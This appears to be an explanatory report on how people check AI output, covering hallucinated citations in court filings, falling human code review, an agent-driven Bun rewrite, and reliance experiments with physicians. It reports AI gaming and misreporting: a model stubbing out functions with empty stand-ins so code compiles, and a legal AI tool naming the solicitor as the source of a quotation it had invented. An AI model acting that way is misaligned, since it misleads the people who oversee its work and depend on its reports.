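| Machine's accuracy alone | Cases investigated | Wrong final decisions | Errors plus cost, per 100 cases |
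|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 80% | 1.0% | 9.0 |
| 87.5% | 41% | 1.6% | 5.6 |
| 94% | 20% | 1.1% | 3.1 |
| 97% | 10% | 0.7% | 1.6 |

The paper's main theoretical result is that a better machine can lead to more errors. When the machine's accuracy rises from 75% to 87.5%, the final decisions get slightly worse, though errors fall again with further improvement. The recruiter is still better off at every step, because the effort saved outweighs the extra errors. Nobody in this model misjudges the machine, so the extra errors don't come from complacency in that sense.

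The figures make human checking look more accurate than it is, because real investigations can reach the wrong answer. They also include only the recruiter's own gains and losses. An employer may lose far more from a bad hire than the recruiter loses from a smaller bonus, and a patient may suffer from an error that the physician never hears about. An amount of checking that is reasonable for the reviewer can therefore be too little for the people who depend on the result.

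The word complacency is more useful when kept for someone who checks less than they would if they knew the error rate and the possible harm. The physician who, after fifty drafts without an error, cut back to opening the results page for one draft in ten may or may not have been complacent in this sense. If each look takes 20 seconds and the model misstates a result in one draft in 500, checking every draft would take almost three hours for each error found. This is clearly worth doing if the error could hide an abnormal biopsy, but perhaps not if it would only give the wrong date for a normal test.

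However, the physician can't learn from fifty drafts that the error rate is as low as one in 500. A model that was wrong in 5% of drafts would still have about an 8% chance of producing fifty correct ones. To rule out a rate of one in 500 with the same confidence, the physician would need about 1,300 drafts without an error. The physician would also have to check all of them properly, because they would count a draft with an unnoticed error as correct.

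## What do court filings show about using model output unchecked?

A lawyer who overlooks an error in a draft is more likely than a physician to find out about it, because a court filing goes to a judge and usually to an opponent who wants to prove it wrong. The judge or the opponent can look up a case that the lawyer cites. If the case isn't in the court's records or any law report, the lawyer can't call the error a difference of opinion, as a physician sometimes could with a diagnosis.

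The duty to check is also unusually clear. A guide for law firms from Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, explains that the lawyer who signs an American court filing is responsible for it, including any citations that a legal research tool supplied. In England, Dame Victoria Sharp held in 2025 in *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* that lawyers who research with AI must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the government's database of legislation. The same duty applies to lawyers who rely on a colleague's AI research.

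An invented case in a filing means that someone skipped a check they owed the court, or did it badly. Judges often investigate how this happened, so their decisions are good evidence of how checking fails, but much weaker evidence of how often it fails.

### Which check did the lawyers skip?

The first well-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit against an airline in a federal court in Manhattan. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) recounts that Judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. The lawyer who did the research had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and the colleague who signed the filing had not read any of the cases. Looking up a single invented case in a legal database would have exposed the problem. The court imposed a $5,000 penalty, partly because the lawyers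 then made misleading statements about what they had done.

The failure in *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith*, an English insolvency case, is more surprising because three solicitors at Pinsent Masons, a large law firm, wrote or approved the letter that misled the court. The judge, Mullen (2026), reconstructed events from the solicitors' messages and 59 pages of their firm's AI transcripts.

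The firm had applied to replace an insolvency practitioner who was changing jobs. The court asked what power it had to release him from liability for the companies he was liquidating. A junior solicitor put the question to an AI program the firm was piloting. The program's first answer was a rule that deals with inspecting court files. When the solicitor asked about rule 12.37, the output wrongly stated that paragraph 5 gave the court an express power to grant release. The solicitor then asked for the exact words, and the program produced a false quotation. The real paragraph 5 deals with who may make an application.

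The invented quotation came with a recommendation to check it on the government's legislation website. The junior solicitor apparently didn't check it, and emailed it to a senior associate without mentioning AI. The senior associate had once searched the Insolvency Act for such a power and found none, but assumed that her colleague had found something she had missed. A partner with more than 25 years' experience then took the quotation at face value and replied that the documents looked "good to go". The senior associate gave the letter only a cursory review because the partner had already looked at it.

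After both had approved the letter, the junior solicitor asked the program for the text of the rule again. The output repeated the invented words and the recommendation to check them. In response to a question about where the quotation came from, the program listed the solicitor as the source, although it had generated the quotation itself ten days earlier. Its last message included a note that a check would take only a few minutes. The solicitor sent the letter nine minutes later. Mullen looked up the rule and found that it did not contain the quoted words.

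Two people reviewed the letter before it went out, so this wasn't direct use. They missed the error because they didn't open the rule itself. The quotation read like a real insolvency rule, so reading the letter more slowly might not have helped. The second review added little because the senior associate was relying on the partner's. When two reviewers each assume the other has checked the source, they can easily catch no more errors than one reviewer would, or none at all.

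The firm then sent a second letter, with a mistake that was harder to detect. When the court pointed out that the quotation didn't exist, the junior solicitor went back to the program and pasted in the whole of rule 12.37. This time the program correctly answered that the words appeared nowhere in the rule and that the firm should admit this frankly. But the solicitor kept asking for changes, and the final version presented the quotation as a summary of several real provisions.

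The senior associate checked that those provisions were accurate before she approved the letter. They were genuine, but nobody had derived the quotation from them, and she later said that at least two had nothing to do with releasing a liquidator. Her check would have caught the first mistake, but for the second letter she needed to ask whether the explanation was true.

Mullen made no final findings against the solicitors, and the junior solicitor gave no evidence. The firm referred itself to the solicitors' regulator. The case is still worrying because the application was unopposed, so if the judge hadn't looked up the rule, no opposing lawyer would have done so.

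### How many cases have courts found?

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, maintains the most widely cited list of these cases, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on content invented by AI, along with a few in which AI use remained an allegation. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the list contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to Hicks.

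About two-thirds of the cases are American. Vaquill downloaded the data on 12 October 2026 and counted 1,492 American cases. Of these, 885 involved people without a lawyer and 587 involved a lawyer. Most of the rest involved other people, such as expert witnesses and judges. *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026), an article for the Maryland bar, gives yearly totals from the same database up to late July.

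| American cases in the database | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases, counted on 27 July 2026 | 11 | 37 | 524 | 668 |
| Cases involving a lawyer, counted on 12 October 2026 | 4 | 14 | 207 | 361 |

The labels seem fairly reliable. When Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, analysed 117 American cases listed as involving lawyers or their staff, it removed only three. Two involved people without a lawyer, and one was a duplicate.

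The table includes warnings and orders to explain a filing as well as punishments. The database records a professional sanction in only 116 of the 587 lawyer cases. The median was $3,000 in the cases where Vaquill found a dollar figure.

### Why the totals are not an error rate

We can't calculate an error rate because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI. If American lawyers filed 10,000 such documents in roughly the first nine months of 2026, 361 cases would be 3.6% of them, assuming one bad document per case. If they filed a million, the rate would be 0.036%. A million is possible, since the federal courts alone had 633,000 civil cases pending in 2025 and most American litigation takes place in state courts.

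The number of AI-assisted filings has also been growing. In a survey that Hicks cites, 96% of law students working at firms in the summer of 2026 said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. The number of fake citations could therefore rise even if each lawyer became more careful. We also can't infer from the counts of 885 and 587 that people without lawyers make more errors per filing, because they may file more documents written with AI.

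Detection has probably improved too. Charlotin started the database in April 2025 and had to search for earlier cases, some of which he may have missed. Judges and opposing lawyers now know what invented citations look like, and several tools can search for them automatically. Some of the rise between 2024 and 2025 could therefore come from better detection, although nobody seems to have measured how much.

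The number of cases in the database is a minimum, because an error is included only if someone notices it, a court discusses it and Charlotin finds the decision. In a lawsuit against the city of Topeka, Kansas, the court warned a man representing himself but didn't establish whether his brief contained hallucinations. Charlotin ran the brief through his own reference checker, which identified at least two, plus several real sources that the brief misrepresented. He sells the checker, so he has an interest in what it finds, but the example shows how a court can suspect an error and still fail to identify it.

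The latest figures appear to show a decline. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and says that there aren't that many cases, all things considered.

The most recent numbers will almost certainly rise, because the fourth quarter was only a little more than half over and cases take time to reach the database. The database contained 2,184 cases on 10 October and 150 more by 23 November. Only 117 cases were from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were from earlier quarters. The fall from the first quarter to the third is harder to explain this way, though it is only a fall in detected errors.

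There is also evidence that newer models don't reliably invent fewer citations. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* describes a test of several generations of OpenAI's general models. Early versions of GPT-4o did much better than GPT-3.5, but GPT-5.1, a late-2025 model that OpenAI has since replaced, had a hallucination rate of 6.57%, a statistically significant step backwards. If each citation independently had that chance of being false, a brief with 20 citations would contain at least one false citation about three times in four.

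The Princeton researchers also found that newer models cite more cases per document and choose less familiar ones, which take longer to verify. A better model could therefore give lawyers more to check. But the researchers tested the models without human review, so their results don't contradict Charlotin's count. Fewer hallucinations may be reaching courts because lawyers now check more, or because more of them use tools that search real legal databases.

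### Does a legal research tool remove the need to check?

Many products for lawyers use retrieval. The software searches a collection of real cases and statutes, then gives the passages it finds to a language model, which writes an answer with links to them. This makes the model less likely to invent a case, but it can still misread a passage or miss the most important case.

Magesh and colleagues tested leading products of this kind in *Hallucination Free?* (2025) and found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%, as UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports. The study counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong about the law or cited a source that didn't support it, so an answer could fail even when every case in it was real. These figures can't be compared directly with Princeton's, which concern false citations. They are now mainly of historical interest because the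 products dated from 2024 and their makers have since changed the underlying models. There seems to be no newer independent test of the same products, so nobody outside the companies can say how much they have improved.

Courts continue to see errors from AI tools sold to lawyers. In *United States v. Farris*, which a federal appeals court decided in April 2026, the lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, an AI tool from Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal research service Westlaw. The court warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers." Among the American lawyer cases that Vaquill counted, 117 entries named a tool. About 57 of these mentioned ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 mentioned a product sold to lawyers. These counts don't show which kind of tool is safer, because we don't know how many lawyers use each and most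 entries don't identify the tool.

A randomised trial gives a fairer comparison. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Schwarcz and colleagues had upper-level law students complete six legal tasks with no AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview or with Vincent AI, a legal tool that uses retrieval. Newer models have since replaced o1-preview, an early reasoning model that worked through a problem at length before answering.

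o1-preview and Vincent AI both significantly improved the quality of the students' work. They also raised productivity, a measure of both quality and speed, in five of the six tasks. The significant productivity gains ranged from about 34% to 140% with o1-preview and from 38% to 115% with Vincent AI, and were especially large for complex tasks such as drafting a persuasive letter. o1-preview deepened the students' legal analysis but also led to some hallucinations in the work they submitted. Students with Vincent AI submitted roughly as many hallucinations as students who used no AI.

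That last comparison matters because people also misremember cases and miscopy citations, so a tool should be judged against the error rate of lawyers working without it. On this evidence, a student with a retrieval tool could produce better work without leaving more false authorities in it.

The trial counted hallucinations in finished work, so it measured the released error rate rather than the draft error rate. Vincent AI may have invented fewer sources than o1-preview, or its links may have made invented sources easier to catch, but we can't tell which from the totals. Law students in an experiment may also check differently from a lawyer who has many other matters open and could lose a licence over a fake case.

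Retrieval changes what a lawyer has to check. When a general chatbot cites a case, the lawyer first has to find out whether it exists. A retrieval tool links to the opinion, which usually settles that in a few seconds, so the lawyer can spend the time checking whether the opinion supports the claim and whether a later court has overturned it. But a lawyer may stop after opening the link and seeing a real case with the right name, which confirms only what retrieval was already likely to get right.

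### What can a lookup catch?

In a separate analysis, the company LawDistrict classified 3,609 AI errors in court documents, according to Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings*. Of these errors, 53% were cases that don't exist, 26% misrepresented a real case, and 20% were false quotations. The article gives little detail about how LawDistrict classified the errors, so the percentages are best treated as approximate.

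Looking up each citation catches the first kind of error. Free Law Project, the non-profit that Hicks writes for, runs a free service that takes a citation and finds the case. Its version for software developers compares every citation in a document with more than 18 million known ones and flags those it can't find. Some flagged citations may be to real cases that are missing from the collection, so a lawyer should check elsewhere before deleting them.

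A false quotation takes a little more work to catch, since the lawyer has to search the opinion for the quoted words. This check is still largely clerical, and nobody at Pinsent Masons did it. Software could do much of it if it had the full text.

Lawyers who only checked that each cited case exists could still miss nearly half of the errors in LawDistrict's sample. For example, Charlotin's entry for a filing in *Tolbert v. State*, a Georgia case from January 2026, lists three false quotations, a misrepresented case and an overturned one, but no invented cases. The filing might well have passed an automatic check that its cited cases exist.

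Catching a misrepresented case requires reading the opinion and deciding what it means, which can be difficult even for a careful lawyer. The judge may have made the remark that supports the lawyer's argument only in passing, so that it doesn't bind later courts, or the result may have depended on a fact that is absent from the new case. Competent lawyers can disagree about how far a precedent extends, so the line between a bold argument and an error may be unclear. The formula for released errors in the first section assumes that each output is either right or wrong, which works well for invented cases but less well for misrepresented ones.

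Publishers sell services called citators, which help establish whether a case is still good law by tracking whether later courts have overturned or criticised it. Hicks notes that citators come with paid subscriptions, and that Free Law Project is building a free one. Until it is ready, a person without a lawyer may be able to confirm that a case exists but not that it is still good law.

Removing a false citation doesn't necessarily repair the argument. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, lawyers in Oregon deleted invented cases from a filing but left in the statements of law they were meant to support. The court held that this did not correct the filing and called it a cover-up. Penalties and costs came to $110,204.38, the largest figure involving a lawyer in the American data. Looking up the citations had shown that the cases were missing, but someone still had to check whether the statements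 of law were true without them.

LawDistrict's percentages probably understate the errors that take judgement to spot, because they cover only errors that someone caught. An invented case is easier to catch and harder to excuse than a strained reading of a real one. If more lawyers use lookups and retrieval tools, the number of fake cases could fall while misreadings stay the same or increase. Charlotin's falling totals would be consistent with that.

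Newer tests have started to look for these less visible errors. Hicks describes research by Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside when they wrote legal briefs. Some briefs also conceded points the client didn't need to give up, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings.

A dropped argument resembles an omission in a clinical note, since the reviewer has no false sentence to find. But a court has even less reason to notice it than a patient's next doctor, because the opponent benefits from the mistake and a judge generally decides the case on the arguments the parties make. A lawyer who knows the client and has read the earlier filings might catch it before the brief is filed. Otherwise, the client may lose without anyone connecting the loss to the model, and the case will never appear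 in a database of hallucinations.

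## What happens when code is produced faster than people can review it?

Programmers can run a model's output to see whether it works, which lawyers can't do with a brief. Programmers can also usually undo a mistake, so accepting code that nobody has read is less risky. At one company studied for 28 months, developers doubled their output with AI, and the share of changes that no person reviewed rose from about one in nine to one in three. Software quality did not visibly collapse, but the usual measures would not detect a slower decline.

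### How a change gets into a program

A programmer or an agent (a model that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps) edits a copy of the code and submits the change to the team as a proposal called a pull request. Automated tests then run parts of the program and compare the results with the expected ones. A reviewer reads the changed lines and can comment, ask for revisions or approve the change. Merging the change adds it to the shared code, and users receive it in a later release. If it causes a problem, the team can revert it, which restores the earlier code, or fix the problem with another change.

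People do only some of these checks. The tests run automatically, although people have usually decided what to test. The reviewer can be a colleague or another model, and some companies also let software approve changes. A change that nobody reads before the merge counts as direct use, even if it passes every test. A revert can't prevent an error from taking effect, and it happens only if somebody notices the error.

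### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written.

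| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

Output per active developer was 2.09 times the baseline. AI may not account for all of this, because other things at the company also changed. He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same months, and their main estimate of the gain linked to AI was about 1.5 times.

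The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load about doubled. Reviewers handled most of the extra work by approving changes without comment. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. A silent approval may follow a careful reading, and some of the increase may be due to habit rather than pressure, but the records don't show how often either is true.

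The number of unreviewed changes grew by more than the percentages alone show, because the total number of changes also rose. For every 100 changes before the target, about 11 had no human review. After it, there were 3.1 times as many changes and 32% were unreviewed, so the 11 became about 99, or nine times as many.

Review also became slower for the changes that people examined. After the first human review, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to reach a decision than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. They received about 9% more human comments but went through no more rounds of revision. The AI-written code may have been harder to understand, or developers may have given the AI harder tasks. Among merged changes that received a human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from start to finish before the surge, 114 hours at the peak and 73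 hours in 2026. The company's overall delays fell in 2026 mainly because fewer changes went through human review.

### Does a flat revert rate show that quality held?

The merge rate fell by six percentage points and the share of pull requests that were reverts declined slightly, though He and colleagues describe both rates as stable. The lower merge rate could mean that the changes got worse, that reviewers got stricter or that developers abandoned more of their experiments.

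This is reasonable evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which is all the study claims, but much weaker evidence that quality held. A fault leads to a revert only if somebody notices it, traces it to a particular change and chooses to undo that change. A security hole can go unnoticed for months, and developers have less reason to revert a change when an agent can write a fix in minutes.

More worryingly, He and colleagues estimate that bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The extra fixes may have repaired old faults that developers finally had time for, or new ones the AI introduced. AI tools also write more consistent pull request titles, which makes fixes easier to identify and could explain part of the growth. Developers were more likely to open a bug fix in the week after an AI-written change, but they were also more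 likely to open a new feature, so they may have been busier overall.

If the rate of released errors stays constant as review declines, the lost review may still have been useful. If drafts are wrong 10% of the time and reviewers catch 60% of the errors, 4% of the released changes are wrong, ignoring any errors the reviewers add. If a better model halves the draft error rate to 5% but reviewers now catch only 20% of the errors, the released error rate is still 4%. It would have fallen to 2% if reviewers had kept catching 60%.

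### How much agent-written code do people review elsewhere?

In public projects, anyone can look up who reviewed a change. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined about 33,600 pull requests by AI agents in popular projects and found no recorded review for 61%, though the people who run these projects may have read some of them without commenting. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged changes written by a person with AI received no review or comment from anyone else.

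*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) calculated the rate of unreviewed merges for each project separately and found that the median project merged almost no changes without review, whether people or agents wrote them. These totals don't describe the typical project because a few large projects can dominate them. Among projects that did merge unreviewed changes, 69% of agents' test changes skipped review, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. For people's changes, the share was between 8% and 14% for every type. Maintainers seem to be choosing which agent-written changes are safe to merge without review.

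People may be reviewing all code less thoroughly, whether or not AI wrote it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) followed 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects, and found that human comments per thousand lines fell for all kinds of changes, including those with no detectable use of AI. Formal human review was typically 8.1 percentage points less common for AI-written changes than for other changes, but this gap disappeared when the study weighted the figures by contributor, so a few prolific people probably account for it.

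### Do agents' changes contain more defects?

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, compared how often merged changes by agents and by people needed a repair within 30 days. They used public GitHub projects with at least 500 stars, a measure of popularity. For each merged change, they looked for a later bug fix that edited the same file. A language model then judged whether the fix repaired that change. In a sample checked by a researcher, 90% of the repairs the model had identified were genuine.

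Over the same period in the first half of 2025, 74 of 2,012 agent-written changes (3.68%) needed a repair, compared with 95 of 4,063 human-written ones (2.34%). Within the same projects, the odds of a repair were 1.62 times as high for agent-written changes (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The difference is probably real, but it could be anywhere from trivial to large.

The method could also exaggerate the gap, because it could find only repairs in the dataset. People wrote 89% of the repairs to human code, so if the dataset holds a smaller share of people's changes than of agents' changes, the search would have missed more of the repairs to human code. The same agent wrote about 70% of the repairs to its own work, so agents' users may also repair small faults that others would leave alone.

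*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) reached a more favourable result with the same underlying dataset. It covered 37,623 pull requests from five agents and a matched human group between December 2024 and July 2025. Teams reverted 6.1% of the changes by OpenAI's Codex, about half the rate for people. The odds of containing a "security smell", a risky pattern such as a password written directly into the code, were 0.63 times as high for agents' code overall as for people's.

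Codex did well on reverts, but Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that 5.5% of its changes needed repairs, the highest rate of any agent. A team that repairs code instead of reverting it would produce both results, so reverts alone are a poor basis for judging an agent or its reviewers. Newer models have since replaced the ones that all of these agents ran on.

Both studies also cover only merged code, so they measure the errors left after merging, not all the errors agents make. Maintainers merged 76.8% of agents' pull requests and 82.8% of people's, according to *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026). The error rates of agents and people before review could therefore differ by more than the two studies suggest.

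Several studies without a human comparison suggest that merging is weak evidence of quality. Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026), in *Beyond Bug Fixes*, ran automatic quality checks on 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents and still found severe problems, although larger changes accounted for most of the differences between agents. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that reviewers often merged security patches with recurring weaknesses while rejecting others over minor issues. Such rejections take up time without helping reviewers catch more of the serious errors.

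Maintainers generally appear to take more care over security. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) found that they merged agents' security-related changes less often than other changes and took longer to review them. But *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) found that maintainers were no more or less likely to accept agents' "silent" pull requests, apparently those that attracted no discussion, depending on their effect on security. About 98.5% of these pull requests left the number of known vulnerabilities unchanged. That is reassuring, though the figure would include any that removed one vulnerability and added another.

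None of these studies compares defects in agent-written changes that a person reviewed with defects in changes that nobody reviewed. A simple comparison would be misleading, because maintainers tend to let the safest changes through unread, so the unreviewed code could have fewer defects even if review removed many. A company could make a fair comparison by choosing at random which low-risk changes to review and looking equally hard for defects in both groups.

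### Moving Bun to Rust

A company's own account shows how one engineer can supervise far more code than he can read. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, has more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves, and memory mistakes caused many of its crashes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate it into Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many of these mistakes. Sumner works at Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025, so he has a stake in the story.

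The original had 535,496 lines of code, excluding comments. Sumner ran about 50 agent workflows over 11 days in May 2026, with up to 64 copies of the model working at once. The workflows added just over a million lines. Reading them at one line a second would take about 280 hours, longer than the 264 hours in those 11 days.

He therefore concentrated on the process that produced the code. He first spent about three hours working out translation rules with the model and tried them on three of the 1,448 files. One copy of the model then translated each file, two others checked the translation for errors and a fourth applied corrections. When the same problem kept occurring, he changed the instructions instead of repairing the code by hand. For example, when he asked for code that would compile, the model replaced troublesome functions with empty stand-ins. He told the reviewing copies to reject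 any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

The main check was Bun's existing test suite, which contains more than a million individual checks. It was written in TypeScript, so it could run unchanged on the new version. Sumner merged the code once every test passed on all six platforms. He had confirmed the tests were actually running and had read much of the code beside the original. He didn't yet consider the new version ready for a general release.

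The tests could catch any difference in behaviour that somebody had thought to check. One test checked that Bun reported an error when it opened a file with 25,000 levels of nesting. The Rust version used memory more efficiently and could read the file, so the test failed. Because an improvement can also fail a test, a person has to decide whether to change the program or the test.

The translation passed every test but still contained errors. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that worked before the port and broke after it, all of which the team has since fixed. In one, the translation put a necessary step inside a check that Rust removes from the released version of a program, so the feature worked in the developers' debugging version but could fail after release. In another, a placeholder number cut the limit on stored file names from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that some real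 projects exceeded. In a third, the program printed a stray letter after package names.

The tests probably missed these mistakes because people had written the tests with the old program in mind. They checked what Bun should do, with earlier bugs as a guide to where it tended to fail. Moving between languages introduced new kinds of mistakes, often in lines that looked almost identical in both languages.

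The nineteen faults in a million lines are only the regressions that people had found by 8 July, less than two months after the merge, so they don't give the error rate. Willison (2026) confirmed that his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, contained the unreleased version of Bun. The new code was therefore already in real use, but his check didn't test how well it worked. The new version also fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig version, although some of those fixes came from work after the port.

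Few projects are as well suited to this kind of supervision. The old program showed what the new one should do in almost every situation, and the tests already existed. A team building a new feature has no old program to compare it with and no existing tests. If an agent writes both the feature and its tests, the same misunderstanding can end up in both.

### Work that tests can't judge

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents a task that no test suite could check. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model access and a separate computing budget to answer each question and write a paper. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's version.

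The agents did all the engineering without human help. They repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code to reproduce every result. The researchers intervened only to fix a fault in the software running the agents, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing.

Both reviewers nevertheless rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other tried a few ways of detecting a problem from a model's internal workings and, when they failed, concluded that no such method could work. That conclusion would not follow even if the agent's code were correct.

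More automatic review did not fix the papers. The agents' own AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts and never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. But the reviewers listed the fatal objections among many minor ones, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. A person was still needed to decide which objection should stop the project.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems, which makes it less likely that one model or its software caused them.

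Data analysis falls between these cases, since a program can run without errors and still give a wrong answer. In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) used a 2016 competition in which statisticians had to write one program to estimate a treatment's effect in 7,700 datasets. The organisers had simulated the outcomes, so they knew the true effects. Perrett and colleagues gave the same instructions to ChatGPT Codex 5.2, which OpenAI has since replaced, and collected 20 programs without correcting any of them.

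Of the 20 programs, three didn't run. Five others made extreme errors, and in two of these the typical error was more than 100 billion standard deviations. Statisticians call an effect of 0.8 standard deviations large. Eight programs did about as well as mid-ranked human entries, and the remaining four did notably worse than the experts. The experts' entries varied far less, though people who enter a competition for statisticians are probably better than the average analyst.

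An average score or a simple count of right and wrong answers would hide this spread. But the largest errors aren't necessarily the most dangerous once somebody looks at the output. A program that crashes gets attention immediately, and anyone who glanced at an effect of 100 billion standard deviations would know something was wrong. A simple automatic limit on plausible answers would also catch it.

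The eight better programs would be harder to review. Their estimates were reasonable, but their 95% ranges missed the true effect too often. Such a range should contain the true effect 95% of the time, and the programs' ranges did so less often than most of the experts' ranges, despite being wider. A reviewer would see a sensible estimate and margin of error, and could discover the problem only by testing the method on data where the true effect was already known.

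## How do professionals learn when to check and when to rely?

Some wrong outputs look like right ones, so a reviewer has to know in advance which outputs to doubt. This requires learning where the tool fails, which signs accompany failure, and how much checking a task deserves. For example, a physician with an AI scribe might learn that it adds examinations that never happened to notes of telephone calls, that a test nobody mentioned is a sign of a bad draft, and that a drug dose deserves two minutes' checking but a clumsy sentence doesn't.

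Experience can teach professionals when to check a model's work and when to rely on it, but only if they find out about their mistakes. Programmers and lawyers are more likely to find out than physicians are. A physician who approves a model's draft of a note with a missing symptom may never hear about the mistake, because the patient recovers anyway or sees another doctor who doesn't connect the problem with the draft.

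Reviewers who get no later feedback know only about the errors they caught themselves, so the error rate they see is the draft error rate multiplied by their catch rate. In the patient-message simulation, reviewers would have seen an error rate of about 7%, although 22% of the drafts were wrong. The more errors they miss, the more reliable the tool looks and the less reason they see to check more carefully. They also learn mostly about the kinds of error they already know how to find.

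Choosing which claims to check also leaves a gap in what professionals learn. A lawyer who opens the sources only for claims that look doubtful will learn how often those claims are false, but not how often the claims that look fine are false.

### Physicians who saw every outcome

Immediate feedback may not be enough either. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments with 223 physicians recruited through an online survey platform. Each physician treated 60 invented patients with a fictitious disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

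The classification was unrelated to recovery. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug. Afterwards, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The researchers took the difference between the two recovery rates as the correct answer.

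| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| **Effective drug (correct rating: 50)** | | |
| Patients who got the drug | 89% | 56% |
| Average rating | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| **Useless drug (correct rating: 0)** | | |
| Patients who got the drug | 78% | 37% |
| Average rating | 67.6 | 47.2 |

In the first experiment, the physicians withheld an effective drug from 44% of the "less sensitive" patients. With real patients, this would have meant about 22 missed recoveries per 100, compared with about 5 per 100 in the other group.

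But the first experiment is weaker evidence of a failure to learn than it seems. A typical physician treated about 27 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 others. With so few patients, the observed recovery rates of two groups with the same underlying rate would differ by 20 percentage points or more about one time in six, so a single physician had no firm grounds for rejecting the labels. The physician also left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how many would have recovered without treatment.

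The physicians' error in the second experiment is harder to excuse. A typical physician left 19 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients untreated and would have seen about 13 of them recover, yet the average rating of the useless drug for this group was 47. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* attributes this partly to an illusion of causality, in which people give a treatment often, see most patients recover and credit the treatment. Physicians who gave the drug more often rated it higher, but this correlation can't show whether the frequent use or the high rating came first. A clinic that relies on a model for easy cases could similarly give the model too much credit, since most of those patients would have done well under any system.

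Neither the physicians' general attitudes to AI nor their opinion of this AI's reliability significantly affected how often they gave the drug. It may not have mattered much that the labels came from an AI. In earlier experiments by the same group, members of the public followed wrong labels in the same way, even though the labels were not explicitly attributed to an AI. The task was also very artificial, because only the label distinguished one patient from another. A physician in a clinic can check a classification against symptoms and records, or ask colleagues, but seldom sees sixty outcomes in a row.

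### Watching an agent instead of approving each step

With agents, users instead choose whether to approve each action before it happens. Anthropic's Claude Code asks for approval by default before actions such as editing a file or running a command, but users can turn on automatic approval. They can also interrupt the agent while it works.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used data from late 2025 and early 2026 to examine how checking and reliance change with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between the agent's start and its next stop), compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

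Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. In its view, new users approve each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users watch the whole task and step in when something goes wrong.

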